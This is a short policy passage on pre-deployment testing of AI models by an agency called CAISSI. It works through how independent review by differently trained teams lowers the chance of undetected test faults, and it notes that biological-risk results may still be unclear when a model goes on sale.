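Errors are easier to catch when an outside team runs the test and CAISSI's staff review it. Suppose a test has a 20 per cent chance of a serious fault, and the testers' own review finds half of such faults, leaving a 10 per cent chance of an undetected one. If CAISSI's staff then found half of what the testers had missed, the chance would fall to 5 per cent. If both teams had trained with the same people and bought tools from the same supplier, CAISSI's staff might find only a fifth of the remaining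 faults, which would leave 8 per cent. The contract should therefore go to a firm whose methods differ from CAISSI's, even if a more familiar firm could start sooner.

Under both arrangements, evaluators could have a clear cyber result but an unclear biological one on day 30, because written answers can't show whether a beginner would succeed in a laboratory. CAISSI could commission a trial with a harmless virus, but the developer would have no legal duty to wait for it. The model would probably be on sale for months before anyone saw the results.
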